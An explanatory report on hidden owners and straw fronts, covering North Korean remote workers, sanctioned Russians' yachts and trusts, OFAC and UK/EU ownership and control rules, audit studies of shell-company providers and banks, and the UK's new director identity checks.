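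Those checks were few, and the workers could pay people to help them pass most of them. The FBI's list of paid services includes appearing on camera, lending a social media account, giving fingerprints or a urine sample, and keeping a laptop plugged in at home. Different people can provide each service, and none of them needs to understand the job. Software is also taking over some of these services. A researcher at Palo Alto Networks told a UN meeting that his team had seen AI turn a North Korean accent into an American one during live interviews. David's visit is more worrying, because the investigators had chosen an in-person check on the assumption that a remote worker could not pass it.

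Some North Korean teams no longer do the work themselves. They win the job, pay a freelancer in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it, and keep the difference. In those cases the principal only connects the people who supply the labour with those who supply the local presence.

Like other hidden principals, the workers cannot go to court if a front steals their money. Chapman had the opportunity, because wages passed through her own bank accounts. According to the FBI, the workers respond to this risk partly by threatening violence, and they have hired Americans to intimidate laptop hosts at their homes.

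## When do relatives, associates and trustees hold assets for sanctioned Russians?

A Russian billionaire under sanctions can hardly sue a front who keeps his property, because producing a declaration of trust in court would show the authorities what to freeze. So sanctioned people tend to choose fronts they expect not to cheat them. The US Treasury, for example, has called the cellist Sergei Roldugin a custodian of the offshore wealth of his old friend Vladimir Putin.

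Another advantage of using relatives is that most parents want their children to have their money eventually, so an owner who puts a company in a daughter's name loses less if she decides to keep it. The transfer also looks like ordinary estate planning, which it sometimes is.

A more formal option is a trust whose beneficiaries are the owner's wife and children. On paper he then has no right to the money, and he needs no secret contract. He can still control the assets in practice if the trustee takes instructions from his nephew, although a beneficiary who objected could sue the trustee.

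### How a gift differs from a sham

OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, uses the term "blocked person" for anyone whose property Americans must freeze. A blocked person who makes a genuine gift keeps no interest in the property, and the recipient can sell it, spend it or refuse to give it back. In a sham transfer, the blocked person formally gives up the property but still has an interest in it.

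OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) lists signs that a transfer is a sham. The recipient may be a relative of the blocked person, may have paid too little or may know nothing about the business. The transfer may have no obvious purpose, or may happen just before or after sanctions are imposed. Other signs are needlessly complicated structures, evasive answers and a blocked person who still uses or manages the property. OFAC treats none of these as decisive. It accepts a sale between unrelated parties at market price in a competitive market as evidence that a transfer was real.

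A genuine gift to a wife would show several of these signs, since she is a relative and pays nothing. In one of OFAC's examples, an oligarch moved his private jet into a trust whose only beneficiary was his wife, and kept flying in it. His flying in it is weak evidence that he still controls the jet, because a husband might well travel in his wife's plane. It would be more useful to know who decides where the plane goes, and whether she could sell it against his wishes.

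The case of Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, is less ambiguous. He transferred a Cypriot investment company, Sentimare Enterprises, to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his four minor children. Young children can't run an investment company or oppose their father's decisions about it. The US sanctioned Potanin in December 2022. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through American banks. In June 2024, it sanctioned Sentimare and the foundations too.

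### The 50 percent rule

The Treasury's 50 percent rule automatically extends US sanctions to any company in which blocked persons together own at least half. It was the model for the suspended export rule on affiliates. A note by the law firm Freshfields, *OFAC Focuses on “Sham Transactions,” Warns Companies to Examine Ownership Structures* (2026), describes how the new guidance builds on the 50 percent rule by looking beyond the stated ownership percentages.

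Suppose two blocked persons, A and B, own 30% and 25% of a company, and people not under sanctions own the rest. B then transfers the 25% to a cousin.

| Situation | Stake that counts as blocked | Is the company blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| A holds 30% and B holds 25% | 55% | Yes |
| B has really given the 25% to the cousin | 30% | No |
| The cousin holds the 25% for B | 55% | Yes |

The share register is identical in the last two rows. In a similar example from Torres Trade Law, a sanctioned person with 60% of a company "sells" 20% to a relative and appears to keep only 40%.

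The date of the transfer also matters. If B's shares were in the United States or in an American's possession when the sanctions began, B could not transfer them without OFAC's permission, even as a genuine gift. B would have had to transfer them earlier, but a transfer just before the sanctions is one of the warning signs.

### Ownership and control in Europe

The EU and the UK also freeze companies that a sanctioned person controls without owning.

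| | Ownership that triggers a freeze | Are different people's stakes added up? | Is control enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50% or more | Yes | No |
| EU | 50% or more | Yes | Yes |
| UK | More than 50% | Not normally, unless the holders act together | Yes |

The company owned by A and B would therefore be frozen in the US and the EU, but not necessarily in the UK. If B gave the shares away but still ran the company, the US rule might no longer cover the company, but a European authority could still freeze it because B controlled it.

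In the UK, a person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could, by any means, get its affairs run as they wish in most cases or in significant respects. Because this definition is so broad, people who owed money to Russian companies saw that they could argue that Putin controlled those companies, and that sanctions therefore stopped them from suing or being paid.

In October 2023, the Court of Appeal considered what counts as control under sanctions law. Two Russian banks, one of them almost entirely owned by Russia's central bank, had brought a fraud claim against the businessman Boris Mints and members of his family. The court let the claim go ahead for other reasons, but one of the judges, Sir Julian Flaux, remarked that Putin could be deemed to control everything in Russia. The British government responded within days that it made no such presumption.

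A month later, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil and Gas*, the High Court rejected the argument in a dispute over an unpaid oil bill. Litasco was the Swiss trading arm of Lukoil, a private Russian oil company. Mr Justice Foxton held that the test concerns influence a sanctioned person already has over the company's affairs, not influence he could acquire. The customer had no evidence that Putin was directing Litasco, even though he could presumably seize Lukoil if he wanted to. In *Hellard v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024), the High Court again declined to infer control of a bank from Putin's general power. These rulings make the test workable because courts now look for evidence about the particular company. They help less with a relative who has never needed instructions, since a father's influence over his son, for example, may leave no record.

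American lawyers worry that their own 50 percent rule is becoming just as vague. The law firm Davis Polk argues that the new guidance erodes the line between ownership and control, and another firm, Paul, Weiss, describes uncertainty after two recent enforcement cases. Lebedeva (2026) goes further in *Sham Transactions & Sanctions Evasion*, saying that OFAC has brought its approach into line with those of the UK and EU. That seems overstated. OFAC describes the guidance as explanatory, without the force of law, and it concerns property in which a blocked person once had an interest. A company that a blocked person manages but has never owned is still outside the 50 percent rule. But if the blocked person used to own the company, there is now little practical difference between the approaches, because continuing to manage it is evidence that they never really gave up their interest.

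### The yacht Amadea

The best publicly documented case of a straw owner for a sanctioned Russian is that of the Amadea, a 106-metre yacht delivered in 2017. Eduard Khudainatov, who ran the state oil company Rosneft from 2010 to 2013, claimed that he had commissioned the yacht and still owned it. US prosecutors alleged that he was holding it for Suleiman Kerimov, a billionaire and Russian senator under US sanctions since 2018. In its complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) put the yacht's reported value at $300 million to $500 million.

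Khudainatov also claimed two larger yachts, and said he had spent at least €1.456 billion on yachts between 2012 and 2014. An economist called by the government did not think he had been rich enough to build even the Amadea. In *United States of America v. The M/Y Amadea*, Judge Dale Ho believed the economist but did not need to settle who had originally paid for the yacht, because he based his decision on a sale in September 2021.

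On 8 September a Cayman Islands law firm formed a company called Errigal Marine. Its owner on paper was Evgeniy Kochman, chairman of the firm that managed the yacht Amadea, and its directors were two of the law firm's own lawyers. Six days later Errigal agreed to buy the yacht for €225 million from Millemarin, a British Virgin Islands company that Khudainatov said he owned. After a first payment of €45 million, Errigal could use the yacht and had to pay its running costs. The remaining €180 million arrived in October, but Millemarin never handed over the title.

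| Part of ownership | Who had it after the sale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Millemarin | Cayman shipping register |
| The right to use the yacht and the duty to pay for it | Errigal | Sale agreement |
| The purchase money | Alisa Gadzhieva, Kerimov's niece, sent it | Bank transfers |
| Actual use | Kerimov's wife and daughter | Records of their trips |

Khudainatov's side said that Gadzhieva had lent the money to Errigal. The supposed loan was unsecured and ran for ten years at 3.5% interest, and the borrower was a week-old company with no assets. Interest alone would have been almost €7.9 million a year. Khudainatov's expert agreed that the loan seemed irrational, but suggested that rich Russians do each other favours. The Errigal director whose signature was on the agreement did not remember it, and a search of his firm's computers found no trace of it. Ho concluded that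 the signature was probably forged and the loan papers fraudulent.

An email from November 2021 suggests why Millemarin kept the title. An employee of the management firm wrote that Kochman had met "the Principal", whom the email does not identify, and that they would leave Millemarin as the registered owner until 1 May 2022. They hoped to re-register the yacht sooner, in March or April, "when the yacht will be a long way from Europe". Millemarin's director was uneasy because the company had received the full price and was now obliged to transfer the title. A judge issued a seizure warrant on 13 April, and the authorities seized the yacht in Fiji.

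Khudainatov's side also described the Kerimovs' trips as charters, but the family had ordered or planned changes to the yacht such as removing a jacuzzi, replacing toilets and relaying a deck in different wood. Khudainatov's expert, a yacht captain, described the changes as minimal, then admitted that he had never known charter guests to make any like them.

The evidence about Kerimov himself is weaker. He visited the yacht in Abu Dhabi in 2020 with a consultant to his family, whom the captain later called the owner's representative. The yacht's security officer told US border agents that Kerimov owned it, though he testified that a colleague had named Khudainatov as the owner. One captain said under oath that he still didn't know who the owner was. Ho had "grave doubts" that Gadzhieva could have found €225 million without her uncle, but he did not decide the question.

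He could do so because anyone who wants to contest a forfeiture, which unlike a freeze transfers ownership to the government, must first show on the balance of probabilities that they have a real interest in the property. Khudainatov missed three appointments to give evidence under oath, and Ho excluded his written statement because nobody could cross-examine him. In March 2025 Ho ruled that Khudainatov and Millemarin were straw owners with "bare title" and so had no right to contest the case. Nobody else had filed a claim, so the government won by default.

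At the time of the ruling, the government was paying around $600,000 a month to keep the yacht, according to Times of San Diego (2025). US authorities oversaw its sale at auction on 10 September 2025 but did not announce the buyer or the price. The exiled Russian news outlet Vyorstka used a maritime database to trace it to a British Virgin Islands company with an address in a Dubai building owned by the developer Damac, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. In August 2026 the American channel CNBC reported that Abbas Sajwani, the son of Damac's founder, had paid $187 million, according to the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ's *Возможная яхта бизнесмена Керимова ушла с молотка за 187 миллионов долларов* (2026). That is about 71% of the €225 million Gadzhieva had paid, converted at the rate in Bloomberg Government's *Russian Billionaire Can’t Scuttle $300 Million Yacht Forfeiture* (2026).

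On 1 June 2026, Khudainatov lost the appeal that the Bloomberg article covered. The appeal judges held that a straw owner suffers no injury when the government takes the property, and that Ho did not have to decide whether Kerimov was the beneficial owner. So no court has found that he was, although news reports often describe the yacht as his.

In *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Petition*, Khudainatov's lawyers, Ford and Kutoroff (2026), object that the government never had to prove its case. They argue that Ho's findings pointed to Kerimov's adult relatives, who were not under sanctions, and that the government could not have taken their yacht. Ho described the wife and daughter as sanctioned, but the Treasury did not list them until November 2022, seven months after the seizure. The argument is reasonable, but the relatives were better placed to make it. If they were the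 real owners, they could have filed a claim, though they would have had to explain where the €225 million came from. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Eduard Yurievich Khudainatov, et al., Applicants v. United States* (2026) shows that Khudainatov had until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to hear the case.

### The Heritage Trust and its managers

Kerimov's family also had a Delaware trust, the Heritage Trust, with more than $1 billion in assets. A Citibank employee who helped manage it testified in the Amadea case that it provided for the wider family and for charity, and that all its money came from Kerimov.

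According to OFAC, the money first entered the US financial system before the US sanctioned Kerimov, through two foreign companies he controlled. Putting it there therefore did not in itself breach sanctions. But OFAC found that he had kept an interest in the trust and had hidden that interest behind other people and layers of shell companies, and it blocked the trust in June 2022. This administrative finding did not require a hearing like the one Ho held over the yacht.

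OFAC has also penalized firms that managed such money. GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, managed an investment for Kerimov through his nephew between 2018 and 2021. It knew that Kerimov was under sanctions and that the nephew was acting for him. OFAC fined it almost $216 million in June 2025. In December 2025 OFAC settled with IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago whose senior managers knew that an investment came from a sanctioned oligarch.

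In a third case, OFAC required less knowledge. An individual who served as fiduciary of a blocked person's family trust, and so was legally bound to manage it for the beneficiaries, also settled in December 2025. OFAC found that the fiduciary should reasonably have known, partly from past dealings, that the blocked person still made decisions through a proxy. A trustee who has dealt directly with an oligarch can no longer safely rely on a deed that gives the oligarch no powers.

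### Abramovich and Melnichenko

Roman Abramovich, who then owned Chelsea football club, changed his trusts before anyone had sanctioned him. In January 2023 The Guardian reported on files leaked from a Cypriot company service provider. The files showed that in early February 2022, about three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, his seven children became the main beneficiaries of ten trusts with assets of at least $4 billion. The youngest child was nine. The UK sanctioned him on 10 March 2022 and the EU five days later.

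Western governments had been threatening sanctions for weeks, so the timing is suspicious, but he was still free to give his money to his children then. Whether the gift was real depends on what happened afterwards, such as whether the trustees still did what he wanted, and the change of beneficiaries doesn't show that. The EU's General Court dismissed his challenge to the sanctions in December 2023, basing its decision on his position in the steelmaker Evraz rather than on the trusts.

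Andrey Melnichenko, founder of the fertiliser producer EuroChem and the coal company SUEK, held his interest in both companies through a trust. Reuters reported in May 2022 that his wife, Aleksandra, had replaced him as the trust's beneficiary on 8 March, the day before the EU sanctioned him.

In June 2022 the EU also sanctioned Aleksandra Melnichenko, on the ground that she benefited from her husband's wealth, and cited the change of beneficiary. It did not have to prove that this transfer was a sham, because the trust's real beneficiary was now under sanctions whether that was her or her husband. OFAC achieved much the same result when it listed the foundations for Potanin's children. This approach is easier for the authorities, but a relative can lose access to her own money without anyone establishing whether she was a front.

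### Relatives who got off the list

EU courts have limited when relatives can be sanctioned. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had sanctioned Violetta Prigozhina as an associate of her son Yevgeny, who ran the Wagner mercenary group. It described her as the owner of one of his companies, but she had given up that company in 2017. She owned shares in other companies, but the Council could not show that they were linked to him at the time it listed her. The General Court annulled her listing in March 2023 because the family relationship alone was not enough to justify it.

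A year later the court annulled the listing of Nikita Mazepin, a racing driver whose father controlled the chemicals company Uralchem. His father's business had sponsored the Formula One team he drove for, but the team had dropped him in March 2022. To renew the sanctions, the Council needed evidence that father and son still had common interests beyond their family tie.

Both rulings concerned the older ground of "association". In June 2023 the EU added a ground that covers immediate family members who benefit from leading businesspeople in Russia. Under this ground the Council no longer has to show a shared business, so it can more easily sanction a wife who receives a large allowance. It still has to show that the relative benefits, so an estranged son who supports himself should not be covered.

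Associates have had less success challenging sanctions in London. Eugene Shvidler, a longtime business partner of Abramovich and a former director of Evraz, argued that the UK's sanctions on him were disproportionate. The Supreme Court rejected his appeal by four to one in July 2025. The government had to prove only that the grounds for listing him were met and that the measures were proportionate to their aim, not that he held anything for Abramovich.

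The Council also removes people from the EU sanctions list without losing in court. Two sisters of Alisher Usmanov, an Uzbek-born metals billionaire, were on the list. The Council removed Saodat Narzieva in September 2022 and Gulbahor Ismailova in March 2025. Ismailova's removal mattered more, because German police had named her in 2022 as the owner, through a trust, of the superyacht Dilbar. After her removal, keeping the yacht frozen required a link to Usmanov himself. In June 2026 an administrative court decided that the Dilbar was no longer subject to EU sanctions, according to BlackSeaNews' *Связанную с миллиардером Усмановым яхту вывели из-под санкций ЕС* (2026).

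## What must company service providers learn about the hidden owner, and do they?

An oligarch who wants to put a yacht in a cousin's name usually needs a company to hold it, and a company service provider often forms that company. Under FATF's standards, the provider must carry out customer due diligence, which the industry calls "Know Your Customer". The provider is therefore often the first business with a duty to ask who the real owner is. Banks have the same duty when the company applies for an account.

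### Customer due diligence in six steps

Suppose a lawyer in Zurich orders a company from a provider in the British Virgin Islands (BVI). The lawyer's client, P, wants to stay hidden, so P's cousin C will hold the shares and pose as their owner.

1. The provider identifies its client. The lawyer placed the order and will pay the bill, so the provider may record the lawyer as the client and look no further.
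2. It asks who the beneficial owner is. The lawyer names C.
3. It verifies the answer, normally with a certified copy of the owner's passport and proof of address. C's passport is genuine. It proves that C is C, but not that the shares are really C's.
4. It asks what the company is for. The lawyer says it will hold family investments, which is true as far as it goes.
5. It monitors the company for as long as it remains a customer. The provider sees the annual fee and any change of director. It probably does not see the bank account, which is in another country and which P runs under a power of attorney.
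6. It reports anything suspicious to the national financial intelligence unit. So far it has noticed nothing.

A careful provider could ask C where the money came from, or for bank records showing that C paid for the investments. But a provider that deals only with the lawyer can't judge how C answers. FATF lets a provider rely on another regulated professional for the identity checks, although the provider remains responsible for them.

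Providers and banks are also supposed to look more closely at riskier customers, such as officials from very corrupt countries. FATF calls this the risk-based approach.

Many governments were slow to impose these duties on company service providers. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports FATF's grades for the rule that extends due diligence to providers, lawyers and similar businesses. FATF graded 114 of 162 countries non-compliant and none fully compliant.

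### What Mossack Fonseca knew about its clients

The Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca formed shell companies for decades, mostly on orders from banks, lawyers and accountants. In March 2016 it discovered that someone had copied 11.5 million of its documents, which became known as the Panama Papers. A second leak covers the following months, when the firm tried to find out who owned the companies it had formed.

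Two months after the discovery, Mossack Fonseca still could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the BVI and 75% of its 10,500 in Panama, according to ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*. The firm had told ICIJ that March that its due diligence was thorough and often went beyond what the rules required.

The firm's lawyer later said that its clients were the professionals who placed the orders, and that it had always known what it was required to know about the owners. This defence has some merit. EuroLatamLex's *Panama Papers* reports that BVI law then let providers rely on overseas intermediaries to check owners' identities. But the arrangement only works if the intermediary can produce the owner's details on request. Nicole Didi, a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of the firm's companies, wrote in March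 2017 that a client had disappeared and she could not find him.

The firm knew it had a problem. One of its directors wrote that relying on certain outsiders to vouch for owners was a "gray area" and could be considered a breach of the law in the Seychelles. Auditors there later concluded that the firm's local office had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations. Internal emails also describe a suggestion that an accountant in Uruguay handwrite and backdate a document to make it look as if the firm had always known who owned one company. The accountant refused, and the firm dropped the idea after hearing that a handwriting expert would easily expose it.

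The 70% figure counts owners missing from Mossack Fonseca's own files, but others may still have known who they were. Some intermediaries had the names and sent them in. Aides to Petro Poroshenko, then president of Ukraine, supplied an electricity bill to prove his identity. An investigator could therefore have found some of the owners, but only by going beyond the BVI to a lawyer or banker in another country. The firm's count of identified owners may also include some straw owners. If an intermediary had sent C's passport, the firm would have had the wrong name on file.

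### Asking 3,773 providers for an anonymous company

Mossack Fonseca might have been unusually careless. To find out how other providers behave, Jason Sharman posed as a customer in 2009 and approached 54 of them. He found it much easier to avoid proving his identity in the United States and other large economies than in tax havens. One Wyoming firm suggested that he pay to use an employee's Social Security number, he recalled in Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016).

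Sharman then repeated the exercise on a much larger scale with Findley and Nielson. For *Global Shell Games*, published in 2012, they invented 21 consultants and emailed 3,773 providers in 182 countries, usually twice, at least three months apart. Each consultant wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what documents the provider needed. The team disguised where the emails came from and wrote again if the provider did not answer the question about documents.

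A later paper, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, gives the results of 7,146 approaches. (The original report says 7,466.)

| Result | Number | Share of approaches | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 61% | |
| Refusal | 747 | 10% | 27% |
| Offer that required identity documents | 1,418 | 20% | 51% |
| Offer with no identity check | 616 | 9% | 22% |

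The original report's main finding was that 48% of replies did not ask for proper identification. More than half of these asked for a copy of a photo ID but did not require it to be certified. The 22% of replies that asked for no identification are the more serious problem, because a provider that never learns a customer's name cannot give it to the police. One provider said in an earlier exchange, "Regarding confidentiality, no information is taken, so none can be given."

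The researchers also worked out how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one anonymous offer:

approaches needed = 1 ÷ share of approaches that bring an anonymous offer

They put that share at 8.7%, or about one anonymous offer for every 11 emails. This measure is generous to the industry because it counts silence, as well as refusal, as a failure for the customer. Even so, sending 11 emails takes an afternoon at most. If each email has the same independent chance of success, someone who sends 25 has about a 90% chance of getting at least one anonymous offer.

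The team assigned the consultants' profiles at random to see whether providers followed the risk-based approach. Some consultants came from low-corruption countries such as Norway, some came from very corrupt countries and said they worked in government procurement, and some came from places associated with terrorism. Providers replied less often to the apparently corrupt customers, but those that replied were less likely to demand certified documents from them than from harmless ones. Customers with apparent links to terrorism received fewer replies and fewer offers to form a company anonymously. One provider offered to do so for such a customer for an extra $25.

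Some of the emails told providers what the international rules were or mentioned penalties for breaking them. Neither made providers more likely to comply, even though Allred and colleagues report that roughly 70% of firms in a later survey did not know about the standards. When emails offered to pay extra for breaking the rules, providers demanded certified documents much less often.

### Why tax havens complied more often

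A customer would have had to approach more than 25 providers in tax havens to get an anonymous company, compared with about 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Many OECD members had founded FATF and spent years pressing tax havens to obey its rules.

American providers seldom replied, but those that did were the most permissive large group. The team made 2,996 approaches in the United States and received 660 replies, of which 274 (42%) offered a company with no identity check. Only 62 of the 660 asked for any documents. In the rest of the world, 16% of replies offered an anonymous company, so the American replies raise the worldwide figure to 22%.

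Findley and colleagues credit regulation, since providers in several countries that license them almost always asked for identity documents, whereas the United States did not license its providers at all. Findley, Gullo and colleagues also compared the results with a database of financial secrecy laws, and found that providers asked for documents more often where the written rules were stricter. But the rules accounted for only 17% of the variation between jurisdictions. FATF's own grades were a worse guide to what providers did. Allred and colleagues found that even a country's grade for making beneficial owners traceable explained less than 4% of the variation.

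The good record of tax havens is hard to reconcile with Mossack Fonseca's files, in which most of the companies without a named owner were in the BVI. The most likely explanation is that the experiment's invented consultants were buying companies for themselves, whereas Mossack Fonseca rarely communicated with owners. A provider can demand a passport from every stranger who emails and still take orders from a Swiss bank without asking for one. The experiment tested only requests from strangers, so it probably makes tax havens look better than they were.

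### Did providers improve in ten years?

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with slightly more than 5,400 approaches.

| Share of approaches | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer that required certified documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer that required uncertified documents | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer with no identity check | 8.7% | 10% |

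Buying an anonymous company now took about 10 approaches instead of 11, which suggests that the companies had become slightly easier to buy after a decade of new laws and large fines. In a sample this large, chance alone would seldom produce a rise of 1.3 percentage points if every email were an independent test. But the team wrote to the same providers more than once, and identical answers from one provider amount to only one piece of evidence.

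The two rounds also used different lists of providers. No official list exists, so the researchers compiled their own from Google searches. They searched more thoroughly the second time, which may have added more firms that never serve foreigners. Between the rounds, some firms had also closed, including Mossack Fonseca, and others had opened. If the second list had a smaller share of tax haven firms, the rate of anonymous offers would have been higher even if no provider had changed its behaviour. But at the first round's rates, this could explain the whole rise only if nearly every firm on the new list was in the OECD.

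Findley, Gullo and colleagues say that the rise may be too small to mean much, and that it is hard to argue that things have improved. That seems right, except that refusals rose by four percentage points, and a customer whom a provider turns away does not get a company. The experiment also left out the public ownership registers that several countries had created by then, because those registers did not require documents.

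### Banks and the "Banking bad?" study

An anonymous company is of limited use without a bank account. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman asked banks to open accounts. Lying to a bank can be a crime, so this time they formed real companies, owned by one of the researchers, and had assistants write to the banks on the companies' behalf. Their earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), describes the design.

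The companies came from places associated with different risks. Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison, the BVI and Seychelles suggested tax evasion, and Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption. A trust in Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. The team also tried to form a company there and was still waiting after two years. Some emails added that the owner would not reveal his identity.

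The team sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and received 3,532 replies, or 23%. The researchers doubted that many of the silent banks were quietly turning away risky customers. About 75% of banks had also ignored a harmless trial email. The team tried to phone 95 of those and could not reach most of them on their advertised numbers.

The team had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be much warier of the risky companies. Banks refused more often when the customer came from Pakistan or insisted on secrecy, but otherwise the differences were small. Banks willing to deal with risky customers asked them for much the same documents as they asked safe ones for. The customer's stated turnover, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference.

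The 2021 draft described banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk", but Findley and colleagues' summary of the study's replication data describes them as "moderately responsive", with small effects. The milder wording fits the extra refusals better. The researchers suspect that bank staff follow a standard procedure for every new account instead of judging each customer. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, made the same complaint in 2019, saying that due diligence too often became "a tick-box process".

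The most important result for nominees is that about a third of the banks' replies asking for identity documents did not say that these had to belong to the owner. The assistants who sent the emails did not own the companies, so a bank that accepted an assistant's passport would have checked the wrong person. The same could happen with a nominee director.

### Using the names of sanctioned Russians

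In another experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) used names that providers had a legal duty to reject. For *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, they took the names of six Russian officials under "Magnitsky" sanctions and changed only the middle initials. The sanctions are named after Sergei Magnitsky, a lawyer who died in a Moscow prison in 2009 after investigating corrupt officials. A Google search for any of the six names brought up the sanctions on the first page. The team wrote to law firms, accountants and company service providers, but left out banks to avoid committing a crime.

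The table gives the results for countries that had Magnitsky laws, before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

| Period | Name used | Approaches | No reply | Offer with no identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to December 2020 | Ordinary | 3,552 | 76% | 4.1% |
| November 2019 to December 2020 | Sanctioned | 236 | 78% | 4.2% |
| May 2022 | Ordinary | 555 | 68% | 7.4% |
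| May 2022 | Sanctioned | 579 | 84% | 3.3% |

Before the invasion, a sanctioned name made no detectable difference. The team sent only 236 such emails in these countries and received ten anonymous offers, so it could have missed a modest effect. But a well-enforced law should have had a large effect. After the invasion, far fewer firms replied to the sanctioned names, although the relevant laws had not changed. Replies also fell in countries without Magnitsky laws, which suggests that the war mattered more than the law. The effect was generally stronger in countries with a law, so the law probably helped once firms were paying attention.

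Firms protected themselves by not answering inquiries, and there is little sign that they checked customers more carefully. In May 2022, 90 firms in the Magnitsky countries replied to an inquiry sent under a sanctioned name, and 19 of them (21%) offered their services without asking for identification. Among firms that replied to ordinary names, 23% did the same.

UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) reports that a sanctioned official needed an average of 14 emails to get an anonymous company in 2020, and twice as many by mid-2022. The tables in the underlying study, which combine all countries, give about 14 and 25. By either count, the official needed only a dozen or so more emails.

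### A genuine passport from a straw owner

Few sanctioned people would apply in their own names. The oligarchs described earlier used nieces, nephews and trusts, and none of these experiments tested whether a provider would detect such a front. The researchers graded providers on which documents they asked for. A provider that asked the owner for a certified passport copy received full marks, even if it would have accepted a copy from any straw owner who claimed to hold the shares.

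In the bank and sanctions studies, the researchers marked a firm down if it accepted the passport of an agent or nominee director. But that only catches a firm that doesn't ask about the owner. C, the cousin in the example, says he is the owner and has a real passport to send. Lu Zhang and Neville Taylor could also have proved who they were.

The figures from the first experiment give a rough idea of how much a straw owner helps. A customer with no documents needed about 11 approaches. Providers offered a company on some terms in 2,034 of the 7,146 cases, so a customer whose straw owner could supply a certified passport would have needed only three or four approaches if the passport satisfied the providers. At the second round's rates, the customer would have needed about four. Some providers would presumably have also asked C about his money or his plans for the company, and might have become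 suspicious, but nobody has measured how many.

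## Have identity checks and ownership registers reduced hired fronts?

A person named on a company register as a director or owner may not exist, may never have agreed to the role, or may not control the company. Since November 2025 the UK has required directors and people with significant control to prove their identity. This seems to have made it harder to invent directors, but nobody has shown that it has reduced the number of hired ones, and it may have increased their number. A straw owner whose genuine passport satisfies a company service provider can also satisfy a company registry.

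### What an identity check proves

Until recently, Companies House accepted almost any name. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. An invented person has no passport, so a document check can detect one unless the criminal has a very good forgery.

An identity check also helps to show whether the person agreed to be named. In its first assessment of threats to the register, Companies House (2024) described how someone used employee details from two data breaches to form 1,020 companies without the employees' knowledge. Under the new system, each person who passes the check receives a personal code, and the company must supply its directors' codes with its annual filing. A thief who has only a name and address cannot supply a code. But Companies House was unsure how far the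 checks would stop thieves with more detailed data.

A code also can't show what its owner thought they were agreeing to. The driver near Moscow who signed English documents he could not read might well have passed an identity check and handed over his code if the colleague who recruited him had asked. The Tax Justice Network has suggested a stronger test, in which the registry contacts the person through a phone number or email address held by another government department and asks them to confirm their role. This would expose most stolen identities, but a paid front would presumably confirm the role.

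Neither test shows who controls a company. Donna, who advertised directorships to her Facebook friends, would have passed both. A bank is better placed to notice that someone else is in control, because it may know who has power of attorney over the account or who withdraws the money. The Tax Justice Network wants banks to report such facts when they contradict the register, and to spend less effort on reporting misspelled names.

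### The first year of the UK checks

The checks were voluntary from April 2025 and became compulsory on 18 November. Directors must now verify their identity before their company can be formed, and its people with significant control have 14 days after that. Existing directors had to verify by the time their company filed its next confirmation statement, an annual filing confirming that its details are up to date, so their deadlines were spread over the following year. They could verify through the government's online login service or an authorised agent, such as an accountant.

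| Date | What the authorities counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | Personal codes issued | 3.81 million |
| 31 March 2026 | Appointments linked to a code | 3.74 million |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | Non-compliance letters sent | 983,000 |
| May 2026 | People with significant control in default | 183,000 |
| November 2026 | Appointments verified | more than 12 million |

The first two rows come from Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) and the next two from Spotlight on Corruption, which obtained the number of letters through a freedom of information request. The last row comes from Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), published on the first anniversary.

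In June 2026 Companies House announced that nearly 4 million people had verified their identity since November 2025, although more than a million of them had done so before then, in the voluntary period. The later figure of 12 million counts a person with five directorships five times, so it does not mean that the number of people tripled. The registry had expected to verify 6 to 7 million people by November 2026, but it did not give the number it had reached in its anniversary announcement.

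The 983,000 letters were equivalent to almost a fifth of the 5.5 million companies on the register. Many probably went to honest people who had forgotten. *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026), a news item from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that the registry found compliance especially poor among people with significant control. Someone who is both a director and an owner has to enter the same code once for each role, and many overlook the second entry.

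Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reported that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statements by 11 November 2026, a week before the transition ended. If the register was still about the same size, about 650,000 companies had not. The registry counted almost all of these as on a route towards compliance or enforcement, and it wants every company to be compliant or on such a route by the end of March 2027. This target is easy to meet because enforcement starts with reminders, so a company could be on the route without having verified anyone. The registry also plans to mark overdue verifications on the public register, but has not given a start date.

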